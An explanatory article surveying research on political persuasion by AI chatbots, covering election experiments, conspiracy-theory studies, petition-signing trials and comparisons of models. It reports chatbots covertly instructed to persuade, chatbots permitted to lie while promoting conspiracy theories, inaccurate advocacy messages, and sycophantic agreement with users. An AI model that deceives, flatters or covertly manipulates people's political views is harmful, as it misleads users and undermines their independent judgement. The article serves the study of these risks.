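# AI chatbots and political disagreement: how they change people's views and whether they help people understand opponents

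## What is being asked and how changes of view are measured

An AI chatbot, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or xAI's Grok, is a computer program that holds a written conversation in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on very large quantities of text until it can plausibly continue any passage, including one that ends in a question. People ask chatbots what a ballot measure would do, why the other party wants what it wants, and sometimes how to vote. Political scientists and psychologists study whether these conversations change users' political views and whether they help users understand people who disagree with them. Published findings vary widely, and a fair part of the variation comes from differences in what researchers measure.

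### Four outcomes

Dana, an invented voter, opposes a plan to charge drivers for entering her city's centre. She rates the plan 20 on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). She wrongly believes that the charge would apply at weekends. She cannot stand the plan's supporters, and wrongly believes that most of them want to ban cars altogether. She then spends ten minutes discussing the plan with a chatbot.

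Dana's support for the plan might rise from 20 to 35. This is attitude change, a shift in a person's stated view on an issue or candidate. She might instead learn that weekends are free but stay at 20, because her real worry is a sister who drives to a weekday shift. She might also find out that most supporters own cars themselves. That would correct what researchers call a misperception, a mistaken belief about what people on the other side think, but it need not make the plan more attractive to her. Her dislike of the supporters is separate too, since she could learn to describe their reasons accurately and still dislike them as much. Political scientists use the term affective polarization for the gap between how warmly people feel toward their own party and toward the other.

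These outcomes can also conflict. A chatbot that argues for the charge with made-up traffic figures may both persuade Dana and misinform her. Some research teams therefore also examine the checkable claims in a conversation, meaning statements of fact that someone could verify or refute.

*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk respondents out of misconceptions about economics and measured whether they moved to the view that academic economists hold. This tests beliefs about how the economy works, which can change without changing policy preferences. Someone who accepts the economists' account of how a tariff affects prices may still want the tariff to protect steelworkers.

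Researchers can measure several kinds of attitude change. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, asked Americans before the 2024 presidential election how strongly they preferred Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, how likely they were to vote, and whom they would vote for that day. Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot raised their stated likelihood of voting by about 2.4 points out of 100, so a chatbot can affect people's intention to vote even when they already support its candidate. People's views on issues can also have little effect on how they vote. The political scientist John Zaller, reviewing later research in *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012), accepted evidence that party supporters adopt their leaders' positions on issues but give those positions little weight when they vote.

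### How a chatbot comes to take a side

A chatbot's answers depend first on its training. Developers train the model on large amounts of text, then adjust its behaviour in a second stage, called post-training, for instance by giving it example conversations to imitate or by rewarding the replies that raters prefer. These stages produce a default response, the answer a model gives when nobody has told it to take a side or be balanced. Tests have found that many models' default responses have a slant, a tendency to favour one political side. Post-training also affects how persuasive a model is. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that they believed were the same size and differed only in post-training. When told to persuade, the August 2024 version moved people's views by 8.6 points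 on a 100-point scale, and the March 2025 version moved them by 11.8.

The second influence is the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives the chatbot before any user arrives. The operator may be the developer, or a company, newspaper or party that builds a service on the developer's model. Users usually do not see these instructions. In persuasion experiments the researchers write them, and the simplest one that Hackenburg and colleagues used was "Be as persuasive as you can". Lin and colleagues told participants that the AI was neutral and non-judgemental, but instructed it to win them over to one candidate. Participants learned this only in the debriefing. Discussing this research with Scientific American, Stephan Lewandowsky, a cognitive scientist at the University of Bristol, said that a developer could design a model around an anti-democratic ideology, and that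 someone else could use prompts to steer an existing model to the same end.

The user's wording also affects the answer. A user who asks for the best arguments against rent control is likely to get a one-sided answer, while one who asks for an explanation of the dispute is likely to get the case for each side. A user who writes "rent control is obviously a disaster, isn't it?" may get agreement, because models tend to agree with or flatter users, which researchers call sycophancy.

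Most of the experiments concern overt persuasion, in which the whole conversation is about one political topic and the chatbot openly argues a side. In stealth persuasion, the chatbot adds arguments for one side to conversations about something else without disclosing it.

### The standard experiment

Most studies of attitude change begin by asking participants to rate a view. Hackenburg and colleagues gave British adults three statements on a single political issue and asked them to rate their agreement with each from 0 to 100 and explain their position in their own words. Lin and colleagues used one scale from 0 (strong support for Harris) to 100 (strong support for Trump).

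A computer then randomly assigns each participant to a group. With enough people, the groups start out alike in age, party, temperament and everything else, including things nobody thought to measure, so any later difference between them must come from what happened in between. In the British experiments, the conversation that followed lasted two to ten turns. Participants could collect their fee after two turns but stayed for seven turns and nine minutes on average. Lin and colleagues fixed the length at three rounds. Immediately after the conversation, everyone rates the same view again.

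Researchers need a control group as well as each person's before-and-after ratings, because answers drift when people are asked the same question twice, and some people guess what the researcher hopes to see. The control group answers the same questionnaire without the persuasion, which shows how much ratings would have changed anyway. In the strictest version, called an active control, the comparison group also chats with an AI, but about a non-political subject. This cancels out any effect of simply talking to a machine for ten minutes. Experiments with other media have also used active controls. For example, *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) tested written messages instead of conversations, and its control group read about subjects such as the history of skiing.

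Studies make different comparisons, which affects the size of the effects they report. In the British experiments, the control group had no persuasive conversation. The American election experiment had no neutral group. It compared people who had talked with a pro-Harris chatbot to people who had talked with a pro-Trump one, so the difference reflects the combined effect of persuasion in opposite directions. The share intending to vote for Harris differed by 3.1 percentage points between the two groups. Among people who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot, that share rose by 2.1 points from before the conversation to after it. The same team's experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs did include a control chatbot for some participants.

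The last step, which many studies skip, is to contact people again later. A month after people had talked with GPT-4o, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted them again and found that between 36% and 42% of the original effect remained. Some people don't respond to follow-ups, and those who do may not be typical. In the American experiment, 16% did not come back, so Lin and colleagues also recalculated the effect on the pessimistic assumption that everyone missing had reverted completely to their old view.

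### Reading the size of an effect

Suppose that 1,000 people rate the statement "The city should charge drivers to enter the centre". Half of them then talk with a chatbot that argues for the charge, and half talk with one about gardening. Both groups start at an average of 40. Afterwards the first group averages 52 and the gardening group 42. The first group rose by 12 points, but 2 of those would have come anyway, so the effect is

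(52 − 40) − (42 − 40) = 10 percentage points.

A percentage-point effect in this sense is the average shift on a 0–100 agreement scale compared with a control group.

Other studies use five-point or seven-point scales, on which a 10-point shift is impossible. To compare results across scales, researchers divide the shift by the standard deviation, which measures how widely answers spread around the average. If answers about the charge have a standard deviation of 25, a 10-point shift is an effect of 10 ÷ 25 = 0.4 standard deviations. On a more divisive question, where answers cluster near both ends of the scale and the standard deviation is 40, the same shift is only 0.25 standard deviations.

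Neither figure gives the number of people who changed sides. Suppose six of ten participants start at 20 and four at 70, for an average of 40. If everyone moves up by 10, the average rises to 50 but nobody crosses the midpoint, and the six opponents of the charge still oppose it, a little less firmly. If instead two opponents move from 20 to 70 and the other eight don't move, the average also rises to 50, but a fifth of the group has switched sides. If all ten start at 45 and end at 55, they all switch. The average shift is 10 points in each case, so you need a separate count of how many people are on each side to tell the cases apart.

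The average also mixes people who start in different places. Someone already at 95 out of 100 can rise by only five points. Hackenburg and colleagues found an average effect of 9.4 points across everyone and 15.2 among those who had disagreed at the start, for whom the chatbot's case was counter-attitudinal, meaning it argued against their existing view. An effect reported only for opponents will therefore usually be larger than one for the whole sample.

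Percentage points can also be misread, because their meaning depends on the outcome being measured. For vote choice, a point is one voter in every hundred, while for a rating it is one hundredth of the scale. Reports on AI persuasion often place the two side by side.

### What human campaigns achieve

Whether 10 points is a lot depends on how much other attempts at persuasion change people's views. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 advertisements from the 2016 American presidential campaign in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. Over 29 weeks, they showed some people campaign advertisements and others a car insurance advertisement, then asked about the candidates. The average campaign advertisement moved a candidate's favorability by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. It moved vote choice by 0.7 percentage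 points, too little to distinguish from zero even in a study of this size. The effects differed little between attack and promotional advertisements, between early and late in the campaign, or between Democrats and Republicans.

Those people watched because a survey asked them to. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, studied real campaigns, combining 40 earlier field experiments on mail, phone calls, door-to-door visits and advertising with nine new studies of their own. In the earlier experiments, contact in the last two months before a general election had an average effect of 0.13 percentage points, or about one voter in 800, which they treat as zero. Contact made long before election day often did have an effect when researchers measured it immediately, but the effect had disappeared in the few studies that measured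 it again later. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) ran a field experiment with advertisements that gathered more than 1.1 million impressions and also found only a small effect on the vote.

Campaigns had larger effects where the ballot carried no party labels. Kalla and Broockman put the average effect in ballot-measure contests at 3.2 points. Their explanation is that in a general election, most voters choose by party label and have already heard most of the arguments. So a chatbot's effect on opinions about a little-known policy should be compared with the ballot-measure figure, and its effect on a presidential preference with the figures for general elections.

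Comparisons in the press and in journals often mix different measures. A commentary in *Nature*, *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), compared an estimate that advertising shifts vote choice by less than one percentage point with Lin and colleagues' result of 2 to 3 points, and concluded that AI persuasion "operates on a different scale". But the first figure is a change in the share of voters choosing a candidate, and the second is a movement along a rating scale. The advertising effect of 0.05 that Coppock and colleagues found on a five-point scale is equivalent to about 1.2 points on a 100-point scale. On vote choice, the before-and-after gains in the American chatbot experiment were 2.1 points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump, still two or three times the 0.7 points for an advertisement.

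### Receiving and accepting

Much of this research relies on the account of persuasion in Zaller's book *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). A message changes a person's view only if the person first receives it, which means coming across it and understanding it, and then accepts it. People who follow politics closely receive the most messages, but they are also best equipped to reject those that conflict with their leanings. The course handout *John Zaller's RAS Model* explains that people resist such messages only to the extent that they know enough to notice the conflict. People who pay no attention to politics might be easy to persuade, but few messages reach them.

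The chance that a message changes someone's view is the chance that they receive it multiplied by the chance that they then accept it, so if either is small, a change is unlikely. In Kalla and Broockman's study of visits to voters' homes, canvassers spoke to voters face to face, so the voters certainly received the message. Close to election day the effect was still about zero, because few of them accepted it.

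Reception is almost guaranteed in a chatbot experiment, unlike in everyday use, because researchers recruit people and pay them to take part. If a conversation moves those who have it by 10 points, but only 2% of the electorate would ever have one like it, the average shift across the electorate is 0.2 points. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, May 2025) uses Zaller's two steps, reception and acceptance, and concludes that chatbots probably posed no substantial persuasion risk at the time, because it was hard to expose enough people to them. People may also receive a chatbot's message without accepting it. In the experiment on economic misconceptions, ChatGPT was less persuasive when respondents perceived it as politically biased.

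Zaller also argued that people seldom have a finished opinion on each issue. They form one when asked, from whatever considerations are uppermost in their minds. If they give the second rating a minute after a conversation, they will draw heavily on what the chatbot has just written. In a follow-up a month later, they may draw less on those arguments and more on what they have heard since.

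## Experiments in which chatbots are told to change people's minds

Lin and colleagues tested overt persuasion on citizens before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Each participant exchanged messages with a chatbot that supported one of the two leading candidates, chosen at random, so some people talked with a chatbot that backed their preferred candidate and others with one that backed the opponent.

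### Three elections

According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a press release on the study, the chatbot was told to be positive, respectful and fact-based, and to acknowledge the person's views while arguing its case. Of the 2,306 Americans who took part, 1,259 preferred Harris at the start and 1,047 preferred Trump. After the conversation, people who had talked with the pro-Trump chatbot were 2.9 points closer to Trump on the 0–100 scale than people who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot. Each chatbot had more effect on people who opposed its candidate than on those who already agreed with it. The gap between the two groups was slightly wider among people who had started nearer to Trump, though that difference is only just distinguishable from chance.

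Some of the American conversations were about the candidates' policies and others were about their personal qualities. The researchers estimated that the two groups ended about 3.8 points apart after talking about policy and about 2 points apart after talking about personality.

Among people who already supported a candidate, a friendly chatbot, meaning one that argued for their candidate, mainly affected their intention to vote. Trump supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot raised their stated likelihood of voting by 2.6 points, and Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Harris chatbot raised theirs by a similar amount. Most supporters could not go higher because they had already put their likelihood at 100. Among the rest, stated likelihood was higher after talking with a friendly chatbot than with a hostile one, by 5.2 points for Harris supporters and 4.0 for Trump supporters.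 The hostile chatbots did not measurably reduce anyone's intention to vote. People's feelings about the parties also did not depend on which chatbot they used, as average warmth toward Democrats and toward Republicans differed by 0.3 points or less between the groups.

The Canadian and Polish experiments produced much larger shifts. In Canada, the chatbots argued for the Liberal leader Mark Carney or the Conservative leader Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, they argued for Rafał Trzaskowski, of the centrist-liberal Civic Coalition, or Karol Nawrocki, the candidate of the right-wing Law and Justice party. The table compares people who talked with one side's chatbot to those who talked with the other's. The last two columns give the difference in the share of people who said they would vote for each candidate.

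| Election | Participants | Gap in candidate preference (0–100 scale) | Gap in vote for the candidate further left | Gap in vote for the candidate further right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | 3.1 (Harris) | 2.2 (Trump) |
| Canada, 2025 | 1,530 | 10.0 | 8.4 (Carney) | 9.8 (Poilievre) |
| Poland, 2025 | 2,118 | 9.9 | 9.5 (Trzaskowski) | 6.3 (Nawrocki) |

The Canadian and Polish figures cover only the people whose chatbots could argue however they liked, about 770 Canadians and 520 Poles. The other participants talked with restricted versions, including one that had to avoid facts and evidence. The Polish voting figures are for the first round, in which people could also choose other candidates. When the researchers asked about a runoff between the two men, the gaps grew to 11.4 points for Trzaskowski and 13.3 for Nawrocki.

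Measured against their own earlier ratings instead, Canadians and Poles moved about 5 points toward whichever candidate the chatbot supported.

It is hard to say why Americans moved so much less. Canadians and Poles talked about the policy issue that mattered most to them, while many Americans talked about personality. But even the American policy conversations produced a gap less than half as large as those in the other two countries. One possible explanation is Kalla and Broockman's argument that most voters in a general election have already heard most of the arguments. This fits the contrast with Canada, since Trump was running for the third time in a row and Carney was running in his first election. It fits Poland less well, because Trzaskowski had already lost a presidential runoff in 2020.

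The effect on turnout intentions was less consistent in Canada and Poland. In Canada, supporters who talked to a chatbot that backed their candidate were not reliably more or less likely to vote overall. In Poland, Trzaskowski's supporters became 4.4 points more likely to vote, but Nawrocki's did not.

### A ballot measure on psychedelic drugs

In Massachusetts, Lin and colleagues tested the chatbots on Question 4, a 2024 ballot measure to legalize and regulate psychedelic substances. About 500 people took part. Those who strongly supported or opposed the measure talked with either a chatbot that argued against their view or a control chatbot. The other 193, whose views were less extreme, talked with a chatbot that argued for one side or the other.

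Strong opponents who heard the case for legalization ended up 14.8 points more favourable than strong opponents in the control group. Strong supporters who heard the case against moved 5.6 points the other way. In the middle group, people who heard opposite cases ended up 22.7 points apart. These estimates are imprecise, particularly the one for strong opponents, which is based on 99 people and could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 24 points. Even the low end is above the 3.2 points Kalla and Broockman found for campaign contact in ballot-measure contests, although their figure is for votes, not ratings.

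The researchers also asked about subjects the chatbot had not been told to argue about. In the middle group, people who had heard the case for psychedelics became about 9 points more favourable to legalizing drugs in general than those who had heard the case against. Opinions on cannabis did not change, presumably because most people already had a settled view of it and an argument about psilocybin gave them no reason to reconsider.

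### What was left after a month

More than a month later, Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again and estimated how much of each person's change immediately after the conversation remained. For candidate preference, the estimate was 34%, or 25% assuming that everyone who failed to return had gone back to their old view. This is the source of the widely reported finding that a third of the effect lasts.

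That estimate is weaker than it looks because it does not compare the randomly assigned groups. It measures whether the people who moved most at the time were also furthest from their starting point a month later. Suppose a woman means to rate herself 65 but drags the slider to 60. She answers 65 after the conversation and again a month later. Her view has not changed, but her answers look like a lasting shift of five points. If every rating is a person's true view plus a little random error, this calculation can give a substantial figure even when the chatbot has had no effect. The researchers adjusted for people's starting ratings, but this does not remove the problem because those ratings contain the error too.

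The direct comparison of people who had talked with the pro-Harris and pro-Trump chatbots avoids this difficulty but is much less precise. The remaining effect on candidate preference was 26% of the original and could not be distinguished from zero. People who had talked with the pro-Harris chatbot were still 3.0 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris, but the difference in intended votes for Trump had disappeared. The American data alone are weak evidence that part of the effect lasts a month, but this is plausible, and the British follow-up with GPT-4o found a partial effect of similar size.

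### Less accurate chatbots on the right

Lin and colleagues had a Perplexity AI model that could search the web score the chatbots' messages from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate). Most of what the chatbots wrote was accurate, but in the American experiment, messages for Trump scored 22.5 points lower on average than messages for Harris. They also had 12 other models, including Grok, Gemini, Llama and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, write an opening reply to 400 of the participants. The gap across these models was 49 points, perhaps because opening messages were the least accurate part of the original conversations. The chatbot for the right-leaning candidate scored about 5 points lower than its rival in Canada and about 6 points lower in Poland. The chatbots for and against psychedelics scored equally well.

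An AI model's verdicts on political truth are questionable, so the team checked them in two ways. On 207 online articles that professional fact-checkers had already rated, the model's scores correlated with the fact-checkers' average at 0.79, whereas the fact-checkers' own scores correlated with each other at 0.62. The team also showed 80 of the model's verdicts on chatbot statements to 407 Democrats and 394 Republicans, whose combined average response leaned toward agreement with each verdict.

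The published examples show another weakness that these checks do not remove, which is that one-sidedness and error both lower the scores. A paragraph praising Harris's transparency received 0, largely for being subjective and biased in her favour, and so did one praising Trump's integrity. A message about school vouchers received 20, partly because it left out the case against them. It also told of a named mother in Las Vegas whose son had benefited from a voucher, and the model's explanation of the score did not address whether she exists. The 22.5-point gap is therefore not a count of extra falsehoods. However, both chatbots were writing advocacy, so one-sidedness alone does not easily explain a gap that size.

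Vargiu and Nai suggest that the chatbots exploited imbalances in what the models had learned, and note that this happened even though the chatbots were instructed to stick to facts. The less accurate chatbots were not noticeably less persuasive. In Canada, people moved 5.2 points toward Poilievre after talking with the chatbot that argued for him, and 4.6 points toward Carney after talking with the one that argued for Carney. In Poland, the two shifts were almost identical.

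### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

Research on conspiracy theories is relevant to whether chatbots persuade better when they argue for the truth. An early study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), reported that conversations with a chatbot lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories. Pennycook and Rand, who went on to lead the election experiments, ran a later study with colleagues, described in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026). They found that belief fell even when people thought they were talking with a human expert, so people were apparently responding to the arguments rather than deferring to a machine.

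These chatbots argued against conspiracy theories, with the evidence on their side. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, also tested chatbots that argued for them. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each talked with a chatbot about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue against the theory with some participants and, with permission to lie, to argue for it with the others. Average belief moved substantially in whichever direction the chatbot argued, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants whose chatbot promoted the conspiracy theory rated it as more informative and collaborative, and came away with more trust in AI, than those whose chatbot argued against it.

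Arguing against a theory produced very large changes more often than arguing for one. It also strongly affected the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while arguing for a theory had little effect on them. A later correction could reverse the false persuasion. Everyone in these experiments began undecided, with room to move either way, so the results do not show that a chatbot could convert a firm sceptic.

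The results also depended on the operator and the developer. When Costello and colleagues instructed the model to provide only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracy theories. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Such refusals may do little to limit ordinary political persuasion, where the developer cannot treat one side as simply false. When another team asked models from four companies to argue about the minimum wage and college tuition, all complied every time.

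### Chatbots compared with campaign videos

In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested whether chatbots are more persuasive than the material campaigns already use. They tested both in the same survey instead of taking a figure for advertising from older research. In August 2025, they randomly assigned 12,988 Americans to one of two issues. On immigration, people either watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents, talked with a chatbot that made the same case, or watched a video unrelated to politics. On the minimum wage, the chatbot argued against raising the federal rate from $7.25 to $15 an hour.

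The researchers measured the share of people who ended up on the side the message argued for, not average movement along a scale. Compared with the group that saw the unrelated video, support for the tuition policy was 13.5 percentage points higher among people who watched the campaign video and 20.3 points higher among people who talked with a chatbot. Someone who moves from neutral to mild agreement on a five-point scale counts as a new supporter, so the 20.3-point difference does not mean that a fifth of the participants reversed their opinion.

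The minimum-wage comparison is less direct because a technical fault made the human video appear as a blank page. The researchers instead used the video's result from their earlier experiment on a similar group of people. After they adjusted for differences between the two samples, the video's effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots.

Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest effects on both issues, 22.4 points on tuition and 15.9 on the minimum wage. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash followed with 20.9 and 14.1. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 reached 19.0 and 11.7, and xAI's Grok 4 reached 18.8 and 12.7. Each estimate has a standard error of a little over one point, so the order of models with similar scores is uncertain. In November 2025 the researchers ran a second experiment with 6,157 people, using Grok 4 again and three newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5). This time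 the chatbot always argued against the participant's existing view. Across the two experiments, Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

The effect of the instructions' wording varied by model. Half the chatbots in the first experiment were simply asked to persuade, and the rest were told to rely on information, the instruction that had worked best in the British experiments of 2025. Overall, the instruction to use information made no difference, but it cut GPT-4.1's effect from 17.1 points to 12.7.

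A typical conversation ran to seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote more than 600 words, while the video lasted a minute at most. Some of the chatbots' lead may come from having more time and more words. A campaign choosing between the two would still care which has the larger effect per person reached, but it would also have to consider how few people will sit through seven turns. The unrelated video is also a weaker comparison than an active control would have been. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) offers a more even comparison, because the human persuaders and chatbots used the same text format, and the AI was again more persuasive.

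### Signing petitions and giving money

People can give a higher rating in a survey without acting on the issue, so *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots can also get people to act. In two experiments, the researchers asked British adults to sign real petitions, collecting 8,000 responses in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026. They matched each participant with one petition, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament, facial recognition or the treatment of pigs on farms. Some participants talked with a chatbot instructed to get them to sign without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. The control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic, such as recycling.

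To sign, people then had to go to a separate web page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organization behind the petition, and press the button. The researchers counted only those who completed every step. People who had talked with the persuasive chatbot were more likely to sign than the control group, by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 points in the second.

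The effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave the organization an average of 8 pence more from a bonus of between 50 pence and £4. They were 11.3 percentage points more likely to let the organization keep the money they had raised when they could switch it to GiveWell, an independent charity evaluator. They clicked slightly more often in a dull task that earned money for the cause, but this result depended on a single petition about child poverty.

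The conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, so these figures do not establish that changed opinions lead to changed behaviour. The first experiment used 15 versions of the persuasive conversation, combining five models with three kinds of instruction. The correlation between a version's effect on support for the petition and its effect on signing was 0.05, or practically zero. In the second experiment, across eight persuasion strategies, it was 0.18, also indistinguishable from zero.

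Hackenburg and colleagues found two reasons for the mismatch. The first is that opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition beforehand, whereas the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Facts about lost woodland can barely raise the support of someone who already thinks the country should protect its trees, but that person may well sign if a chatbot gets them to decide to do so today. Someone who sees no need for the petition may learn a good deal from the same facts and soften their view, but still not sign.

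The second reason is that versions of the chatbot from which people reported learning more had larger effects on opinion but not on signing. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for getting signatures; it raised signing by 16.2 points. Helping people make a concrete plan for when and how to act raised signing by 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of increasingly firm commitments raised it by 20.6. A chatbot that could mix all the strategies had the largest effect, 23.7 points.

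The finding of no correlation calls for some caution because the researchers correlated results across versions of the chatbot, not individual people, and had only 15 versions in one experiment and eight in the other. With so few, they could easily have missed a moderate relationship, especially since the eight strategies differed so little in their effects on signing. The safer conclusion is that a campaign cannot use a study of opinions to predict which chatbot would bring in the most signatures. It is also unclear whether the results extend to voting, since signing a petition takes a minute and people did it during a session they were paid for.

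### Whether participants say what researchers want to hear

Even if these numbers are accurate, they may not show that anyone's view has changed. Someone who has just spent ten minutes with a chatbot arguing for Carney can guess what the study is about, and she may move her rating toward Carney out of politeness or because that seems to be the expected answer. Neither random assignment nor an active control removes this problem, because the chatbot's argument gives away the expected answer, while a control chat about gardening suggests no political answer.

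The best evidence that participants weren't just being polite comes from chatbots that Lin and colleagues had argue for a candidate without using facts or evidence. These chatbots made the expected answer as obvious as the unrestricted ones did, so participants who were only being polite should have moved just as far. But the gap between the two groups fell from 10.0 points to about 4.2 in Canada, and from 9.9 to about 2.2 in Poland. Politeness could still explain part of the remaining gap.

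Warnings provide a second test of whether participants are simply giving the answer they think is expected. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), about 3,200 Americans talked with a chatbot that was trying to change an attitude or belief, and some were warned first. The warning cut the chatbot's effect by roughly 46%. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) likewise found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent made it less persuasive, even though nearly all of its claims were accurate. If participants were simply giving the expected answer, telling them the chatbot's aim should have made that easier. But a warning about manipulation also hints that the researchers would like to see some resistance, so participants who wanted to please them would change their views less.

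The petition signatures are harder to explain away, because people are unlikely to give a campaign group their real name and email address, and agree to its future emails, just to please a researcher. Some may still have signed partly out of politeness toward the chatbot, but that politeness would be part of how the persuasion works, as it is when someone signs a petition to oblige a friendly canvasser at the door.

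Together, these tests make it unlikely that the effects are due only to participants being polite, but they do not show how much of a 10-point shift is due to politeness.

### Why a survey cannot supply the audience

Because the researchers arrange every conversation, these experiments measure the effect of a conversation but not how often people would have one. Participants in the petition study earned about £12 an hour, and Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that it may be difficult to get the same attention from people without paying them. Vargiu and Nai add that real campaigns surround people with competing messages. In these experiments, most participants heard one case and gave their ratings straight away, before they could hear an opposing one.

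Wardle (2026) argues that research on chatbots that counter false beliefs mostly treats persuasion as a short-term change of attitude in a randomized trial. This measure is reasonable, but it leaves out what people go on to read, whom they talk to and whether they return to the subject.

The large effects in surveys have led some observers to look for similar effects outside them. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence of any, even though every campaign and intelligence agency can use the same models. This is a fair objection to treating a 10-point survey effect as a forecast, but the absence of evidence is hard to interpret. Real elections have no randomized control group, and a covert operation that moved a close race by half a point would leave few traces in the result.

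A better test is to have an assistant try to persuade people while they use it for their own purposes. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) reports a field experiment of this kind, in which participants' views hardly changed.

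## Why these conversations persuade, and how AI compares with human persuaders

Chatbots change people's stated views in experiments, and researchers have started to work out why. The largest attempt is the British study by Hackenburg and colleagues, which *Science* published in December 2025. Its three experiments covered 76,977 adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. The researchers randomly varied the model, its post-training, its instructions and the information it had about the person to estimate how much each contributed to persuasion.

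### What makes one chatbot more persuasive than another

The table shows how many points each change added, on average, to the effect on people's views.

| Change | Points added |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message from the same model | 2.9 (GPT-4o), 3.6 (GPT-4.5) |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
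| Choosing each reply by its predicted persuasiveness, open models | 2.3 |
| Choosing each reply by its predicted persuasiveness, commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence instead of a plain instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The GPT-4o figure comes from comparing the two versions directly, so it differs slightly from the gap between their effects when each is measured against the control group.

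Larger models are more persuasive, but a small gain takes much more computing power. The clearest evidence comes from open models, which anyone can download and modify. The researchers gave these models identical conversational training, so differences in post-training could not explain the results. Persuasion rose by 1.8 points for every tenfold increase in computing power. Among commercial models, which companies post-train in their own undisclosed ways, size made no reliable difference. The newer version of GPT-4o moved people by 11.8 points, more than GPT-4.5 (10.5) or Grok 3 (9.1), though outside estimates suggest both are considerably larger than GPT-4o.

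The team also trained models specifically to persuade. Training a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment made no measurable difference. Having the chatbot choose among several drafts worked better. The researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would shift someone's view. At every turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted shift. This raised the effect of a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to about 9, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

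Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people with modest computing resources could build highly persuasive chatbots and avoid the safeguards on commercial ones. That may well be right, but their own small model relied on a version of GPT-4o, which they had trained through OpenAI's service, to pick its replies.

The researchers tried eight instructions, most of them based on theories of persuasion. Telling the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 points compared with 8.3 for the plain instruction to persuade. Moral reframing (arguing from the other person's own moral values) and deep canvassing (drawing out the person's views at length before arguing) did worse than the plain instruction, although both have a good reputation among campaigners.

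The researchers then used the results to predict which combinations of model, training, instructions and personal information would work best. In the 500 conversations with the highest predicted effects, the average effect was 15.9 points, and 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

### Tailoring the argument to the person

Much of the public worry about AI persuasion concerns microtargeting, which means fitting a message to what the sender knows about the recipient. In the British study it helped very little, adding 0.4 points on average and less than one point with every method tested. Some chatbots were given the person's rating of the issue and the reasons they had stated. In the later experiments, the training data could also include details such as age, education and party, and the model that picked replies could use them.

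An earlier experiment had a similar result. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write short messages on four issues, tailoring some to the reader's demographic and political traits. The tailored messages moved people's views by 4.8 points and the untailored ones by 6.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Messages that used nine traits did no better than messages that used one. Teeny and Matz warned against reading too much into these results, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz* that they did not show that AI personalization cannot work.

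The best-known evidence that personalization works has since become weaker. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, arranged 600 short written debates in which 900 people argued an assigned side against either GPT-4 or another person. Some opponents could see the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had this information, participants' odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher than in debates between two people without it. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive opponent in 64% of cases where one was more persuasive than the other (1.81 ÷ 2.81). Without the information, the odds were 22% higher with GPT-4 than with a human, but this difference was not statistically significant.

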